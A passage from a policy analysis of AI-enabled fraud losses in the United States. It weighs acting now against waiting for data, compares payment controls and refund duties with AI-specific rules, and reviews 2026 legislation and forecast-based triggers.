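Losses in 2035 are ten times higher on the high path than on the low path, but the cost of delay is less than twice as high, because the paths have little time to diverge by 2028. Uncertainty about 2035 is therefore a poor reason to put off a measure that would work now.

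A measure aimed only at frauds known to involve AI would save much less than one that reduced all fraud. It can reach at most the $893 million in losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025, and cutting that by 20% would save about $180 million. The true AI-linked figure is probably nearer $9 billion, but banks and investigators can't apply an AI rule to a case unless someone has noticed the AI. Even if criminals lost access to AI altogether, they would still take most of that money by older methods. On the central estimate, AI caused only about $2 billion of the 2025 losses, half of what a 20% cut in all losses would save.

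### The case for acting on AI now

Fraud losses can grow substantially while Congress considers a bill. During their early boom, losses to business email compromise (BEC) grew 64% a year, doubling every 17 months. *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026) describes the progress of the GUARD Act, which would let local police spend existing federal grants on fraud investigations. Senators introduced their version in July 2025, and the House passed its own 14 months later, in September 2026. Losses growing at BEC's early pace would have risen by more than three-quarters in that time.

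Regulators are not much quicker. In February 2024 the FTC finalised a rule that lets it sue people who impersonate businesses or government agencies and recover the proceeds, as The Record reported. The FTC then proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a scammer who uses AI to pose as a victim's grandchild, and asked whether to hold a firm liable if it knew or had reason to know that criminals were using its AI for impersonation. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) shows that the agency was still arranging a hearing on the proposal almost ten months after publishing it.

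Delay also costs victims money they rarely recover. According to the FTC, the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 2,651 cases in 2024, out of about 860,000 complaints. Banks froze $469 million, 72% of the money at stake in those cases but less than 3% of all losses reported to IC3 that year (own calculation).

Past fraud waves give reason to act early but little reason to target AI in particular. Fast phases usually lasted three to six years, so a law that takes three years can miss most of one. But only three of 16 fraud types grew by more than 38% a year for about a decade, and fast early growth was a weak predictor of later growth. Better checks, a shortage of accounts for criminals to use, and police action probably slowed the earlier waves. Governments did not succeed in any of them by taking away the tool that criminals used to deceive people.

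Taking AI away from fraudsters would be especially hard, since small open models can write effective phishing emails and safety filters missed the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested. The next table shows how effective a measure aimed at AI would have to be to save as much as a 20% cut in all losses. The 2035 shares come from the ten-year forecast. The 2025 share is the $2 billion of AI-caused losses divided by IC3's total, so it is slightly lower than the 12% given earlier for cyber-enabled fraud alone (own calculations).

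| Case | AI-caused share of losses | Cut in AI-caused losses needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, central | 10% | Impossible |
| 2035, low | 22% | 91% |
| 2035, central | 38% | 53% |
| 2035, high | 61% | 33% |

No rule on AI companies that governments have proposed so far seems able to cut AI-caused losses by half. Such rules might cut losses by a third if the most damaging scams came to depend on advanced agents that only a few companies supply. That possibility is the best reason to prepare rules for AI companies now, even though they would reduce losses only slightly at first.

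### Measures that ignore the technology

Criminals use AI mainly before the payment, so a payment delay works as well against a cloned voice as against a human impersonator. If AI helps gangs persuade so many victims to pay that they run short of accounts to receive the money, controls on those accounts become more valuable as AI improves.

Liability gives companies a reason to apply such controls. British banks must refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, and UK Finance reports that they reimbursed £354 million in 2025, or 61% of all APP losses. UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants social media companies, marketplaces and telecoms firms to share the cost and have enforceable duties. It says that 66% of APP cases start online and 17% by phone or text.

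UK Finance has an obvious interest because its members pay the refunds, but its figures show where duties might help. Online cases account for 32% of APP losses, and the far fewer cases that start through telecoms networks account for 28%. The average loss is about £1,100 for an online case and £3,800 for a telecoms case (own calculations). A duty on phone companies could therefore save nearly as much money as one on platforms while dealing with about a quarter as many cases.

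The American technology industry objects to such duties. NetChoice, a trade group, argues that Washington too often regulates the platforms that criminals exploit instead of pursuing the criminals. There is a good argument for pursuing them, since closing a scam compound stops its fraud whether or not it uses AI. But criminals abroad are hard to reach, as the FTC has found. It has brought about 150 cross-border cases in two decades, and gathering evidence abroad can require a request to a foreign court, which may refuse.

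The FTC has made it a priority to sue the companies that give foreign scammers access to American customers. In 2025 it reached a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, without needing a raid or an extradition. The FTC alleged that Paddle had collected card payments for tech support scammers in Cyprus.

Payment controls have a better record than raids. Losses from refund fraud fell by about 70% after the US tax agency tightened its checks, and the British firms that had received the most scam money cut the amount they received by more than half. Griffin and Mei found that scammers carried on after most of the Asian bans, raids and arrests they studied. But the effect of payment controls can fade, as it did with British card fraud.

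Cryptocurrency is the largest gap in bank rules. A rule that cut only the losses not involving cryptocurrency by 20% would save $1.9 billion a year at the 2025 level, less than half the $4.2 billion saved by cutting all losses by 20% (own calculation). Banks could prevent more losses by also delaying transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, because many victims buy their coins with money from a bank account.

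### The case for waiting for better data

Congress could reasonably ask how large the losses it is trying to reduce are, since the FTC's high estimate of actual losses is six times its low one and the FBI has only one year of data under its AI label. Without a baseline, a government also can't tell whether its policy worked. Frontier could evaluate the British rule only because 19 payment firms supplied comparable data from before and after it. Bagdoyan similarly argues that estimates of fraud help governments judge the return on what they spend to prevent it.

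Policymakers would learn little about growth by waiting, because the forecast's damping factor will remain uncertain until at least 2031. On the median path, delaying a 20% cut in losses until then would add $24 billion to victims' reported losses (own calculation). In past waves, too, most phases of fast growth would have ended before there was enough data to settle the question.

Waiting is easier to defend for rules that apply only to AI, because a year's delay currently costs perhaps $200 million to $400 million (own calculation, assuming the rules would cut known AI frauds or AI-caused losses by 20%). Better data should come first. A survey or a common set of categories needs at least two rounds of data collection to show a trend, so each year's delay in starting postpones the first useful answer by a year.

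### American policy in late 2026

Congress and the White House have mostly chosen measures that don't address AI, and have concentrated on criminals abroad. The White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), an executive order signed on 6 March, gave federal departments 120 days to write an action plan against the gangs behind scam centres and created a unit to coordinate federal work against them. It also called for sanctions, visa restrictions and trade penalties on countries that tolerate the gangs, and gave the attorney general 90 days to recommend whether to compensate victims from seized funds. The order doesn't mention AI, and it places no liability on banks or platforms.

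The Dismantle Foreign Scam Syndicates Act, which the House passed on 18 November 2026, would create a federal task force. According to *House passes Josh Riley-backed bill targeting overseas scam networks* (2026), it would also authorise sanctions and help foreign investigators. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *House Passes Select Committee-Supported Legislation Cracking Down on China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), its chairman says the centres take more than $10 billion a year from American families and urges the Senate to act. The committee concluded that Chinese enforcement patterns had let the networks grow, though it found no state conspiracy. The task force's success would therefore depend partly on governments that have tolerated the gangs.

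The Romance Scam Prevention Act, which President Trump signed on 20 October, will require dating services to warn anyone who has communicated with an account they ban for fraud. Shiel (2026), in *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*, explains that victims often keep talking to the scammer elsewhere after the profile has gone. The warning applies whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. According to FTC data Shiel cites, romance scams cost consumers $1.47 billion in 2025, more than the FBI's total for all complaints labelled as AI-related.

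The country still has no national strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) called for one in April 2025, after finding 13 agencies working largely independently. The FBI agreed to lead it and listed what it would need, including new laws, more money and a working group. But Bagdoyan told senators in January 2026 that the agencies hadn't said whether or when any of this would start. Two months later, the ABA Banking Journal's *GAO reports little progress in federal coordination in fighting scams* (2026) reported that most agencies had either not carried out the GAO's recommendations or disagreed with some of them.

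Senators have proposed remedies in two bills. The *National Strategy for Combating Scams Act of 2025* would legally require the FBI to follow the GAO's recommendation, according to Sen. Gillibrand's office. The *ReportScams.gov Act* (2026) would set up a steering committee, an action plan and a single website for information about scams.

Bills about AI itself have made less progress. On 3 August, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the following bills as introduced but not passed by either chamber.

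| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Raise penalties for financial crimes committed with AI |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | Ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud |
| AI Scam Prevention Act | Ban AI impersonation with intent to defraud; require disclosure in AI calls and texts |
| QUIET Act | Require disclosure in AI robocalls; raise penalties for AI impersonation |
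| SCAM Act | Make platforms verify advertisers and act against fraudulent adverts |

The SCAM Act, which isn't limited to AI, could prevent the most losses because it would cover the adverts that lead people into fake investments. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act is less promising. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2025) describes maximum penalties of $1 million to $2 million in fines and 20 to 30 years in prison, which won't deter a gang leader whom American police can't arrest.

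In June, a Senate committee advanced another bill, the NO FAKES Act, which would make platforms remove unlicensed AI replicas of real people (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). That could take down some fake celebrity adverts, but removal notices can't stop private phone calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission moved to outlaw AI-cloned voices in robocalls, but scammers already break the law and have little reason to obey another rule.

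None of these measures would make American banks refund customers who authorised a payment.

### Which measures hold up under each forecast

The verdicts below are judgements that combine the savings calculated above with the record of earlier waves.

| Measure | Losses stay near $20 billion | Losses reach $59 billion | Losses reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions and a national loss estimate | Worth doing | Worth doing | Worth doing |
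| Faster freezes and stricter checks on receiving accounts | Worth doing | Worth doing | Worth doing, but too weak alone |
| Refund duties shared by banks, platforms and telecoms firms | Probably worth doing | Worth doing | Worth extending to cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Broad payment delays that cost $6 billion a year | Only if unreported losses are large | Worth doing by 2029 | Worth doing by 2027 |
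| Duties on AI companies | Little gain | Useful addition | Needed |
| Longer sentences for using AI | Little gain | Little gain | Little gain |

The measures in the first three rows can go ahead now. The others should depend on what happens to losses, and the 2027 figures, due in spring 2028, would be a good first test. We calculated the thresholds ourselves.

| Observed value | What it would suggest | Response |
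|---|---|---|
| IC3 total above $33 billion in 2027 | Growth is still 26% a year and the boom isn't fading | Introduce broad payment delays |
| BEC losses above $5 billion in 2027 | Growth is back to about 30% a year, and company checks are failing | Require banks to confirm changed payment details by a second channel |
| More than 146,000 investment scam complaints in 2027, with a lower average loss than in 2025 | Cheap conversations are reaching people with less money | Impose duties on AI companies and messaging services |
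| Police find gangs taking large sums with no human staff talking to victims | Labour no longer limits fraud | Plan for the high forecast |
| IC3 total below $23 billion in 2027 | The boom is ending | Add no costly measures |

A jump in reporting could trigger a false alarm, so officials should check the first and third thresholds against bank data on confirmed frauds before acting. They would also need powers ready to use, because a bill introduced after the 2027 figures and moving at the GUARD Act's pace would not pass even one chamber until mid-2029.
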